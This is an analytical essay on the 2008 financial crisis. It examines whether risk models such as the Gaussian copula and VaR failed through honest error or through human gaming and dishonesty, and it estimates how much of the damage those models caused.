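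The copula and VaR are clearly models by this definition. So is a mortgage program that predicts defaults, but not one that only rejects loans above a fixed share of the home's value. JPMorgan's VaR model would count even though it ran on spreadsheets, but the faulty division alone would not, because it is simple arithmetic. The definition also would not cover the old capital rule that set the risk weight of a AAA tranche at 0.2, even though the rating came from a model.

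The definition of a model doesn't involve computers. Someone who works out Vasicek's formula with a pencil is using a model without automation, while a program can automate a fixed rule without using a model. Calling 2008 a model failure is therefore not quite the same as calling it an automation error.

The regulators' idea of model risk also covers human mistakes. It includes harm from decisions based on a model's output, and the Federal Reserve notes that even a sound model with accurate results can carry high risk if people misapply it. Using a model beyond its original purpose, as the agencies did with ABS CDOs, adds to the risk. The guidance also tells banks to validate outside software and to consider what happens if several models share an assumption. Both would have been useful advice to a bank relying on CDO Evaluator in 2006. But the guidance is for banks, chiefly those with more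 than $30 billion in assets, and they face no penalty merely for ignoring it.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. These are the systems most likely to take over deciding and acting, but the regulators call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and for now leave banks to govern them through their general risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

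### How much automation the argument needs

The risk models were automation if the word means a program doing all or part of a task that a person used to do. Programs did most of the analysis, and many people acted on the results without doing their own. If automation means a system that acts with no person in between, the ratings and VaR models don't qualify, and mortgage underwriting qualifies only in part.

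The argument from 2008 needs only the weaker version, because an automation error can be a wrong output as well as a wrong action. A defender of the boundedness claim could fairly reply that the limit was meant for machines acting alone, and that in 2008 a person approved nearly every purchase. That reply is weaker for investors who approved purchases because they believed a wrong rating than for bankers who knew the rating was wrong and used it anyway.

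## Whether the errors were honest

Premise 2 of the argument from 2008 says that the people who built and used the models believed the results. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, distinguished errors from violations, and his distinction helps to test this premise. An error is an action that unintentionally goes wrong, either because people carried out a good plan badly or because the plan was bad. A violation is a deliberate departure from the practices that keep a system safe. People who commit violations rarely want an accident; someone who props open a fire door usually just wants to save time.

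A rating can start as an error and later become a violation. Moody's rated the first CPDO notes without knowing that its model had a bug, but its rating committee knew about the bug when it left the ratings unchanged in April 2007.

Using a model known to be flawed is often harmless, since every model simplifies and users can allow for known flaws. A forecaster, for example, can adjust for a model that tends to predict too much rain. The practice becomes dishonest when users expect the flaw to give a wrong answer in their favour and present that answer as sound.

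A banker in 2006 could sincerely expect house prices to keep rising and still doubt that a AAA tranche of an ABS CDO was nearly riskless, so the two beliefs have to be judged separately. Most of the evidence that the errors were honest concerns house prices, while the evidence against this is mostly about ratings.

### What mortgage analysts expected

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers forecast the losses on a pool of subprime loans under five scenarios for house prices and assigned a probability to each scenario.

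| Scenario for US house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios with rising prices | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| "Pessimistic": no growth | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown": a fall of 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The forecasts of losses were good. House prices eventually fell by more than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22% on a group of deals with loans from roughly the same period. The probabilities assigned to the scenarios were weaker. The two most favourable scenarios together received a probability of 30%, and they assumed that prices would grow by at least 8% a year for several years. Even if the loss is assumed to be 6% in all three favourable scenarios, the weighted average loss is only about 7.3%.

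Other banks' analysts made the same mistake. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, economists in the Federal Reserve System, reviewed analysts' reports from the boom and found that analysts generally understood how disastrous a fall in house prices would be but thought it unlikely. This looks like honest error, because an analyst who wanted to hide the danger would hardly have published the 17.1% loss estimate.

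It is less clear whether the optimism was reasonable. Gerardi, Foote and Willen argue in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* that academic economists did little to counter it at the time. Löffler (2008), however, used standard statistical models of US house prices and data from 2005 or earlier to produce stress scenarios worse than the fall that followed. These scenarios were within the range of probabilities that banks say they consider in risk management. Löffler concludes that risk managers failed to use the tools they had, or that their superiors overruled them. Failing to use the tools is negligence, which is compatible with honest belief. Overruling risk managers who used them looks more like a violation, but Löffler's calculation can't show which happened.

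Lehman's figures also conflict with the AAA ratings. In the meltdown scenario, the analysts expected massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches of subprime deals. A CDO built from BBB tranches would then have lost nearly everything, including the money in its own AAA tranche. Anyone who accepted the 5% probability of a meltdown should have put that tranche's chance of loss at 5% or more, about fifty times what a AAA rating was supposed to mean.

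That doesn't prove anyone at Lehman made the connection. Banks often split mortgages and CDOs between departments, as the rating agencies did. But the information needed to doubt the ratings was available in 2005, even to people who were optimistic about housing.

### The homes that securitization managers bought

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that alarm bells were "clanging inside financial institutions" before the collapse. If so, the people closest to the mortgage business should have been careful with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at the homes those people bought and sold.

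"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" looked up people registered for the securitization industry's main conference in early 2006 in public property records until it had a sample of 400. Most were vice presidents, managing directors and others of middle rank who traded, priced or issued mortgage securities. The paper compared their property records with those of 400 analysts who covered large listed companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned large bonuses, but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

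Managers who saw the crash coming might have sold homes between 2004 and 2006. Timing a sale is difficult and moving is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues also checked whether managers avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones, a weaker sign of awareness.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and upgrades, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
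| Second homes and upgrades, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second homes and upgrades, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either comparison group in all three years. Most of the yearly differences could be due to chance, but after adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the gap between managers and analysts in 2005 was significant at the 1% level. The gap was larger in Southern California than around New York, although California's boom and bust were more extreme. The Californian comparison rests on only 52 people. Over the whole decade, the managers' housing investments did significantly worse than the other groups'.

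Large bonuses might explain the purchases. The managers' average income when they bought a home rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. Someone who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, and should have bought a cheaper home relative to income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers did so, though their income data are noisy. The managers also sold many of their boom-time purchases between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they expected their high incomes to last.

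Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" and pointed out that people betting against the housing market also bought mansions, including the founder of the hedge fund Magnetar. This is a fair warning about individual cases, since rich people buy houses to live in and may not mind losing money on them. It is a weaker objection to a comparison of 400 managers with other well-paid people who also like big houses. There, the objection works only if the managers saw the crash coming and still wanted extra homes enough to buy more of them than people who did not see it coming.

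Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have hedged by betting against housing stocks. They also point out that these managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about subprime loans. The purchases also don't show what the managers thought of the securities. In emails that came out in later lawsuits, people, including some who put CDOs together, called mortgage products garbage. Someone who believed that could still have bought a beach house if they expected the products to hold their value until house prices stopped rising.

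The test also can't show why the managers were unaware of the danger. Cheng and colleagues mention research on wishful thinking and on how pay can distort beliefs. A trader whose bonus depends on rising house prices may find it easy to believe that they will rise. Because the trader really believes this, the result counts as an honest error as defined here, but anyone trying to prevent similar errors would still have to examine how bonuses are set.

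### What bank chiefs lost and what they had already taken out

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 98 large US banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's total pay. Chief executives who knew that their banks were about to suffer enormous losses would have had a strong reason to sell.

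More than three quarters of the executives reported no sales of shares in 2007 and 2008 apart from those linked to exercising options. The executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though a few very large losses raised this figure, and the median loss was $5.1 million. They could in theory have kept the shares and bought protection against a fall in price, but US rules require executives to report such trades, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none. Only 12% of their previously granted options would have been worthless if exercised at the end of 2006, compared with about 70% at the end of 2008.

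Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more to lose. When the amount a chief executive stood to gain or lose from a change in the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's stock return during the crisis was 9.6 percentage points lower. They suggest that these executives took risks they mistakenly thought would benefit shareholders. They found no sign that larger cash bonuses or more options made a bank perform worse.

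Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) reply in *The Wages of Failure* that losses since 2006 are only part of the account. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers had received since 2000.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
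| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

The 5.6 million shares held by Bear Stearns's longtime chief executive fell in value from $963 million at the peak in January 2007 to $61 million when JPMorgan bought the firm. But by then the five executives had taken out about $600 million more than their stake had been worth in 2000, and the bank never recovered any of their bonuses. Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, a later study of the 14 largest US financial institutions, mostly supports Bebchuk and colleagues and disputes the view that the banks' losses came from risks nobody foresaw.

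The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fahlenbrach and Stulz ask whether the executives saw the crash coming. Bebchuk and colleagues ask whether the executives' pay rewarded them for taking too much risk, and show that it could have. They agree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz on the first question, accepting that the executives would have sold everything if they had expected their firms to collapse in 2008. They also grant that the executives may have failed to recognize the risks.

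That makes it unlikely that the heads of these two firms committed deliberate fraud, at least fraud that they expected to end in ruin. They may still have been dishonest in a weaker way. An executive who receives a bonus every year and never has to return it has little reason to ask how long the profits will last. Such an executive can keep using the models without believing they are right, as long as they seem unlikely to fail this year.

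Other insiders also seem to have been confident until very late. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of AIG, whose division had insured CDO tranches, told investors that it was hard to imagine a realistic scenario in which AIG would lose even a dollar on those contracts. MacKenzie and Spears cite figures that put AIG's later losses on ABS CDOs at $33 billion. Cassano may have overstated his confidence to reassure investors, but AIG kept the contracts.

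### Booking ten years of profit on the first day

The quants and traders who used the Gaussian copula for corporate CDOs were much less trusting. Well before the crisis, some of the model's developers criticized it in interviews with MacKenzie and Spears and gave a practical reason for using it anyway.

Suppose a trader sells a client a ten-year deal for $100 million, and the deal is worth $95 million according to the bank's model. The bank can record the $5 million difference as profit at once, or record $500,000 a year for ten years. Traders' bonuses depended on the profit recorded each year, and few traders expected to be at the same bank ten years later, so they wanted to record all the profit on the first day. One interviewee recalled that in the early years of the market, traders would sell a deal at 100 when the bank's own system valued it at about 70, and that a single trade could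 bring in $20 million of recorded profit.

The energy company Enron had recorded profits this way with little restraint, and regulators and auditors became stricter after it went bankrupt in 2001. They wanted the inputs to the valuation to be observable, and they had to be satisfied that the bank had hedged the deal so that later price changes would not wipe out the profit.

The copula helped with both requirements. Nobody can observe a default correlation directly, and estimates from share prices were easy to challenge. But once standard CDO tranches began to trade, a bank could use the correlation that made the copula match a tranche's market price. Auditors accepted this figure as observed, partly because everyone used the same model to get it. Risk controllers also used the model to judge whether a deal was properly hedged. In January 2007 one quant described a model's main role in an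 investment bank as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss), and said that without it a bank's traders would leave for its competitors.

Using a better model could even cost a trader money. If everyone else sets prices with the copula, hedges based on a better model will look wrong and may lose money for years. The trader will probably have left the bank by the time market prices reflect the better model.

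These users had already seen how the model could fail in a small crisis in May 2005. Hedge funds had sold insurance on the lowest tranches of standard corporate CDOs and bought it on the middle ones, in proportions meant to balance. On 5 May Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk, and the funds rushed to close these positions. The price of insurance rose on the lowest tranches and fell on the middle ones, so the funds lost on both sides. On some days the standard model could not match market prices at all.

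Accounts differ on what the traders believed. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible". A market participant whom MacKenzie interviewed in January 2007 rejected that story, saying that "no-one is that stupid" and that traders knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. The second account may partly reflect hindsight, though it fits what the quants were saying. Either way, the market went back to the same model within months.

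This is a fairly pure example of the middle case between error and violation. The users knew about the flaw and did not believe the model, but they expected other banks to keep using it, which made it a good guide to tomorrow's prices. It was questionable, though, for them to use a model they distrusted to assure auditors that future profits were secure.

This verdict doesn't apply to everyone who used a copula. Departments other than the derivatives desks often handled ABS CDOs, and bankers there usually did only fairly simple modelling, if any. One quant said these products were "either less quanted or not quanted at all". So the people who best understood the copula's faults mostly didn't make the securities that ruined the banks. Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It estimated the risk of ABS CDOs from market prices instead of past defaults, and MacKenzie and Spears suspect that this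 helped it get out of subprime mortgages in time.

### Loans and ratings that people bent

Some of the dishonesty was in the data that went into the models, but missing information is different from false information. Lenders gave each loan a code showing whether they had verified the borrower's income and assets, taken the borrower's word for them, or not asked. Investors who bought loans with unverified incomes knew the lender hadn't checked them, even if they didn't know how many of the borrowers had lied.

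Other details were false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, in a study that Cheng and colleagues cite on careless lending, compared what sellers told investors with other records of the same loans. They found misrepresentation in roughly one loan in ten, such as a second mortgage that the seller had not disclosed. Even a risk model that works perfectly will underestimate losses on such loans, and the error is the software's only in that it did not detect the misrepresentation.

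The rating agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's model was more accurate than its ratings. They report that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied, and that the usual reasons for adjusting a rating do little to explain the difference. Here the harm came from overriding the model, though a model with better inputs would have allowed even smaller AAA tranches.

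*Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares two ways competition could inflate ratings. Issuers might shop around for the most lenient agency, or an agency might relax its own standards to match a rival. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a single rating, though they should have been safer if shopping were the only cause. The two agencies often disagreed about correlations and the quality of the pool, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to adjust its result upwards. This pattern is hard to explain as two groups of analysts independently making the same honest mistake.

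The most direct evidence comes from the US government's case against Standard & Poor's. The firm settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half of it a federal penalty and the rest for 19 states and the District of Columbia. According to the Justice Department, the firm admitted that business concerns had affected its decisions about its rating models. The department's *Statement of Facts*, which Standard & Poor's agreed to, covers updates to one of these models, CDO Evaluator, in 2004 and 2005, when the firm was telling the public that fees did not influence its ratings. Stuart Delery, then the department's third-ranking official, said that executives had set explicit goals for market share and had interfered with the release of an updated model to protect the firm's business.

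Standard & Poor's also acknowledged that it kept giving mortgage securities good ratings while people inside the firm increasingly realized that the loans were going bad. The settlement did not require it to admit wrongdoing, PBS reported, so "fraud" is the government's word. But according to the agreed facts, people at the firm had reason to think a result was wrong and let it stand because correcting it would lose the firm business.

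Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017, for about $864 million, also without admitting liability. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, without telling the market at large.

None of this shows that Standard & Poor's was dishonest when it chose a correlation of 0.3 in 2001, which looked cautious at the time. The dishonesty seems to have come later, when the firm had better information and far more revenue to lose.

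### How gaming enlarges a small error

A model can be right on average and still do great harm if people can choose what to apply it to. Suppose an agency's model gives every bond of one grade a 2% chance of default, but half of these bonds really have a 1% chance and the other half a 3% chance. If a buyer picks bonds at random, the errors cancel out and the pool is about as risky as the model predicts.

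Now suppose other investors can roughly tell the bonds apart, so the 3% bonds pay more interest. A CDO builder needs a pool that passes the agency's test and pays as much interest as possible. The test treats all the bonds the same, so the builder takes the 3% bonds. Vasicek's formula shows the effect on a large pool with a correlation of 0.2.

| Bonds in the pool | Average chance of default | Chance that more than 10% default |
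|---|---|---|
| What the model assumes | 2% | 2.1% |
| Picked at random, half of each kind | 2% | 2.0% |
| Three quarters 3% bonds | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| All 3% bonds | 3% | 5.0% |

Choosing only the 3% bonds raises the chance of a heavy loss from 2.1% to 5.0%, although the agency's model is no worse than before. The risk rises proportionally more for the AAA tranche at the top of the CDO. If the builder makes that tranche as large as the model allows at a 0.1% chance of loss, and defaulted bonds are worth nothing, it starts losing money when about 23% of the bonds default. With a pool of 3% bonds, the true chance of that is 0.34%, more than three times the chance of loss the rating is supposed to represent.

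The same thing can happen with correlation. A model that uses 0.3 for every pair of subprime securities does not penalize a CDO builder for filling the pool with securities from the same year, backed by loans in the same few states. If those securities pay slightly more, they will end up in CDOs together.

CDO builders deliberately sought bonds that paid more than others with the same rating. A year before the crisis, one market participant told MacKenzie and Spears that "the game" was to create highly rated tranches that paid significantly more than ordinary bonds with the same rating. Some bankers used yield-seeking optimization programs to do this quickly. The bankers who described these programs did not say outright that they were looking for the riskiest bonds. But as MacKenzie and Spears point out, a bond usually pays a high yield because investors consider it risky, and people in the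 business knew that.

MacKenzie and Spears therefore attribute the crisis to resourceful people who exploited the role of ratings in deciding what investors could buy, rather than to bankers who blindly trusted a formula. They also describe counterperformativity, in which using a model makes it less accurate. The rating agencies assumed modest correlations, which encouraged bankers to build so many CDOs of BBB tranches that these CDOs displaced the more careful buyers. The defaults that followed were far more correlated than the models had assumed.

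Gaming a rating depends on someone else believing an error. If the agency had known that half the bonds had a 3% chance of default, it would have rated them lower, and if the investors had known, they would have demanded more interest. The CDO builder profits from the gap between the rating and the market's opinion, and that gap exists because the agency or its customers are honestly mistaken or aren't checking.

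An optimization program that maximizes yield subject to a rating test will choose the 3% bonds even if no one at the bank has an opinion about them. A banker who ran it in good faith, believing that equal ratings meant equal risk, would have built the same pool as a cynic. The interviews suggest that cynics were common among users of such programs, but the damage to the pool did not depend on their motives.

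### Who believed what

The premise is true of some people in the chain and false of others.

| Link in the chain | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Lenders and loan sellers | Mixed. They disclosed many weak loans as weak, but misreported a substantial minority. |
| Mortgage analysts at banks | Mostly honest. They understood the danger and gave it too low a probability. |
| CDO builders | Honest about house prices, on the whole. Many knew that they were exploiting the ratings. |
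| Rating agencies | Probably honest when they first set the correlations. Later they let business concerns affect models and ratings. |
| Corporate CDO desks | They knew the copula was flawed and used it for prices, hedges and bonuses. |
| Chief executives | Most did not foresee the crash. Their pay gave them little reason to look for it. |
| Investors in AAA tranches | Mostly honest, though many did no checking of their own. |

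Banks belong in the last row as well as the third, because they bought or kept so many of the tranches. Merrill Lynch lost $26 billion on ABS CDOs and Citigroup lost $34 billion. A firm that knew these securities were worthless would not have kept them. Still, one part of a bank could game a rating while another part relied on it, as UBS's risk controllers relied on ratings.

Premise 2 is therefore too simple. It describes the forecast of house prices fairly well, and probably the original estimate of correlation, but not the misreported loans or the agencies' later conduct. It fits the CDO builders' view of housing but not their view of the ratings. A defender of the boundedness claim can't dismiss the whole case as fraud, because the fraud and gaming worked only as long as many people believed the wrong numbers. But someone who cites 2008 as a trillion-dollar honest error has to subtract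 the losses that would not have occurred if the people who knew better had acted on what they knew.

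## How much of the damage the models caused

The argument from 2008 works only if the models' error caused trillions of dollars of damage. People who make the argument tend to cite the output lost in the recession, which is the largest figure available. Banks' losses were much smaller, and investors' losses on the wrongly rated securities were smaller still. The investors' losses follow fairly directly from the models, and for the worst-rated securities they came to less than half a trillion dollars.

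### Losses on the securities

MacKenzie and Spears cite ABS CDO losses of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS, or $115 billion in all. AIG had insured tranches that others held, so it absorbed losses that the banks it insured would otherwise have taken.

The most careful count for the whole market is *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It covers 727 publicly traded ABS CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, with a face value of $641 billion. By March 2011, 213 of these had paid down or liquidated, and investors in them had lost $161 billion of the original $208 billion. For the 514 still running, the researchers added up the write-downs to that date, estimated the value of some 23,000 underlying securities and calculated what each tranche would get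 if the CDO sold everything at once.

Write-downs totaled an estimated $420 billion, or 65% of the amount issued. About 71% of those write-downs had already happened when the estimate was made, so the total depends only partly on estimates of value. Senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average, junior AAA tranches 80%, and everything below AAA more than 90%.

Investors as a group probably lost less than the $420 billion. Other CDOs made up 14% of the average CDO's assets, and when one CDO owns a tranche of another, the same loss appears in both. If CDO tranches also made up 14% of all the assets by value, they came to about $90 billion. Most of them became nearly worthless, so the total could include up to $80 billion of losses twice. Another $201 billion of the assets were credit default swaps, in which the CDO insured a mortgage security instead of buying it. The buyer of the insurance gained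 whatever the CDO's investors lost on a swap. At the average loss rate, about $130 billion moved this way from people who trusted the ratings to people who bet against the securities.

Ordinary AAA mortgage-backed securities did far better. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA-rated private mortgage-backed securities had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. Cordell and colleagues count about $5.6 trillion of private mortgage-backed securities issued between 1998 and 2007. If 85% of that was AAA, a 2.3% loss is about $110 billion, spread across a market many times larger than the one for ABS CDOs.

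Ospina and Uhlig therefore doubt that bad ratings on mortgage-backed securities were a major factor in the crisis. But their data exclude CDOs, which had the worst AAA ratings. Investors who fled ABS CDOs in 2008 were right to, and may even have been too optimistic. Cordell and colleagues cite an estimate from early that year that senior AAA tranches of recent CDOs built from BBB bonds would lose 43%. The actual loss was over 70%. Most of the ordinary AAA mortgage securities that fleeing investors sold, however, went on to pay.

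### Losses at the banks and in the economy

Banks also lost money on ordinary mortgages, commercial property, company loans and credit cards. In April 2010 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that banks worldwide would write down $2.3 trillion between 2007 and 2010. Even if banks had borne all the ABS CDO losses, those losses would be less than a fifth of that total. Many of the other loans went bad because borrowers lost their jobs or customers in the recession, so the IMF's figure includes some effects of the crisis.

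Lost output is harder to measure, because economists have to estimate how the economy would have grown without the crisis. In *How Bad Was It?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) put the US loss at $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or 40% to 90% of a year's output. They compared actual output with three estimates of its trend. The first continued the growth of output per person from 1984 to 2007, which averaged 2.1% a year. The second used output per working-age adult, since the population was ageing. The third took the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of potential output, meaning what the economy can produce at normal levels of employment, and removed the effect of the recession. In each case they added up the shortfall from 2008 until 2023, when they assumed output would be back on trend.

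They also accounted for the record oil prices of 2008. In their model, these prices alone would have caused a small recession like that of 2001, with unemployment rising to 6.5%. The low end of the range includes only the loss beyond that recession.

*Financial Regulatory Reform*, a 2013 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed other people's estimates of the crisis's cost instead of making its own. The estimates ranged from several trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office's figure was $5.7 trillion by 2018, but it covered only the gap between actual and potential output, not any damage to potential output itself. Some studies of earlier banking crises found permanent losses worth more than a full year's output. GAO calculated that the 2008 crisis could cost more than $13 trillion if it was like those.

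Neither study separates the cost of the financial crisis from that of everything else that slowed the economy. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the crisis was to blame, and GAO warns that its costs are hard to disentangle from those of government policy, among other things. Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018), in *The Financial Crisis at 10*, tried to isolate the financial part. They measured financial stress by how much extra companies pay to borrow in the bond market, after subtracting compensation for default risk. They used data for 1973 to 2006 to estimate how output usually responds when this premium jumps, then used that estimate to simulate the years after 2007 without the financial shock.

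In the simulation, output fell by only 1.5%, much as in the mild recession of 1991. By the end of 2017, simulated output was 5% below the trend that forecasters had expected in 2007, while actual output was 12% below it. The difference of 7 percentage points is the simulation's estimate of the loss from the financial crisis. At 2007 income levels of about $50,000 a person, 7% is $3,500 a year. If the loss never ends, its present value at a 5% discount rate is $3,500 / 0.05, or $70,000 for every American.

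| Estimate | US cost | What it compares with actual output | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, as GAO reports it | $5.7 trillion | Potential output | To 2018 |
| Atkinson and colleagues | $6 trillion to $14 trillion | Trend before the crisis, or potential output without the recession | 2008 to 2023 |
| GAO's upper case | Over $13 trillion | Trend before the crisis | Permanent |
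| Barnichon and colleagues | $70,000 a person, or about $21 trillion | A simulation without the financial shock | Permanent |

The last row is the largest mainly because the loss continues forever. The first ten years of that loss come to about $27,000 a person, or $8 trillion, which is within the Dallas range. The model was also fitted to 1973–2006, a period with no crisis of this size, so the result depends on large shocks working like small ones. The same three economists argue in *Are the Effects of Financial Market Disruptions Big or Small?* (2020) that most earlier studies found small effects because they averaged the large harm to output from sudden credit shortages with the small benefit from easier credit.

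Barnichon and colleagues leave a good part of the shortfall unexplained by finance, which matters for premise 3. If the crisis also caused 7/12 of the Dallas estimate, it cost about $3.5 trillion to $8 trillion. This adjustment is crude because the two studies use different trends, but it gives a more reasonable total to divide among the causes than the headline figure.

### How the losses multiplied

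Even $3.5 trillion is more than eight times the write-downs on ABS CDOs. Danielsson, who directs a research centre on systemic risk at the London School of Economics, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets* that potential losses of less than $200 billion on subprime mortgages brought down the financial system in 2008, although a $200 billion fall in the stock market would barely matter. The difference depends mostly on who bears the loss and how they have borrowed.

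Suppose a bank has bought assets worth 200 with 190 of borrowed money and 10 of its owners' money, called equity. If the assets lose 5% of their value, the equity is gone. A pension fund that owns the same assets without debt would lose the same amount but could still pay its bills.

The bank is in more danger if it has to renew its borrowing every morning. A lender that charges 5% a year earns about $14 for lending $100,000 overnight. If it expects to lose a tenth of its money when a bank fails, a 1 in 730 chance of failure that night is enough to cancel the interest, so it's safer to ask for the money back. Once some lenders do so, the bank has to sell assets quickly, which raises the risk of failure for the lenders who stay.

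The size of a firm's losses is a poor guide to whether it collapsed. Bear Stearns wrote down only $2.3 billion on ABS CDOs, while Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion, according to figures that Cordell and colleagues cite. Yet Bear Stearns suffered a fatal run in March 2008, and Citigroup survived with government support.

The misrated tranches contributed directly to the damage because other firms had borrowed against them. Cordell and colleagues note that AAA tranches of CDOs were among the assets backing asset-backed commercial paper, short-term notes that money market funds bought in large amounts. The buyers of these notes did not want to study subprime mortgages, and when the ratings became doubtful in August 2007, many of them stopped renewing the notes. Securitization had also made it hard to know which firms held the losses, so lenders had some reason to avoid any firm that might hold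 them.

### Collateral calls on AIG

AIG shows how a bad rating on a security could drain a company of cash before the security defaulted. AIG had set aside very little money for the CDO tranches it insured. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral if the market value of the tranches fell far enough, or if the rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. A bank might demand up to $200 million on a $1 billion tranche whose price had dropped to 80 cents on the dollar, even if the tranche had paid everything due so far.

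Goldman Sachs made the first big demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. AIG disputed the prices that Goldman used, but hardly anyone was trading the tranches, so neither side could easily show that it was right. The demands grew over the next year. The agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, the day of Lehman's bankruptcy. The downgrade entitled the banks to billions more when nobody would lend AIG the money.

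Without the collateral clauses, AIG would have paid out slowly as the tranches defaulted, while its other insurance businesses kept earning. It would still have lost a great deal on these contracts, because the losses on the tranches were real. The clauses required AIG to hand over cash within days rather than over years, and the Federal Reserve had to supply it.

### Selling because a risk figure has doubled

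VaR limits can also force a bank to sell. Suppose the bank with equity of 10 in the earlier example keeps its VaR, the loss it should exceed only rarely, no larger than its equity. When VaR is 5% of assets, the bank can hold assets of 200. If markets become more turbulent and measured VaR doubles to 10% of assets, it can hold only 100. The bank must then sell half its assets, although it has not yet lost anything.

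| What happens | Equity | VaR as a share of assets | Largest permitted assets | Amount the bank must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 10 | 5% | 200 | 0 |
| VaR doubles | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Prices fall by 1%, VaR stays the same | 8 | 5% | 160 | 38 |
| Prices fall by 1% and VaR doubles | 8 | 10% | 80 | 118 |

A single bank might manage this without trouble. But if many banks have similar limits and assets, they all need to sell at once, which pushes prices down and raises the next VaR figure. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) make the general point that firms using the same model see the same risk and sell together, so nobody is left to buy and prices fall further than the news justifies. *Endogenous Risk*, an earlier essay by Danielsson and Shin, is named for risk that comes from traders' reactions to each other rather than from outside the market.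 VaR leaves this risk out because it ignores the effect of the bank's own sales.

The process also runs in reverse. If VaR falls from 10% to 5% of assets during a calm period, the bank can borrow another 100 and buy more assets, and its purchases help keep the market calm. This borrowing may have done more harm than the forced selling, because it would have left banks with large debts by 2007.

Adrian and Shin found a pattern of this kind in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014). Large financial firms borrowed more relative to their equity when VaR per dollar of assets was low and less when it was high. This fits the example but doesn't prove that VaR limits caused the pattern, because lenders could produce it too. If the bank's lenders require it to fund 5% of its assets with its own money, it can hold 200 in assets. If they raise the requirement to 10%, it can hold 100, the same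 numbers as in the example, without anyone using a VaR model. Nervous lenders forced sales in many crises before VaR existed.

VaR models were also slow to reflect risk. UBS's VaR figure for its super senior tranches was close to zero when the losses began, so its VaR limits could hardly have forced it to sell them in the summer of 2007. Selling under VaR limits probably contributed to the crisis but did less damage than lenders' withdrawals.

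### Two failures that stayed small

The Gaussian copula had already failed in May 2005, in a small crisis that traders called the correlation crisis. Investment banks had sold their customers many investments that mimicked the middle tranches of corporate CDOs. This left the banks with a risk they wanted to shed, and the hedge funds caught in the crisis had taken it on.

After the downgrades of General Motors and Ford, one large fund apparently got out first, and its trades moved prices against the others, which then tried to get out too. The episode resembled 2008 on a small scale, with a faulty model, a crowded trade and selling that caused more selling. Some hedge funds and a few banks lost heavily, but no well-known firm went bankrupt, and few newspapers covered it.

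MacKenzie and Spears point out that the economy was in good shape at the time. And the downgraded companies were two car makers, so the downgrades gave lenders no particular reason to doubt the banks. Danielsson argues more generally that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock.

The copula failed on corporate CDOs a second time, and more severely, in 2007 and 2008. As investors began to fear a general collapse, insurance on the safest tranches became so expensive that on many days no correlation value would make the standard model match market prices. Quants had assumed that creditors always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes. They patched the model by letting recoveries fall in a bad economy, and went on using it.

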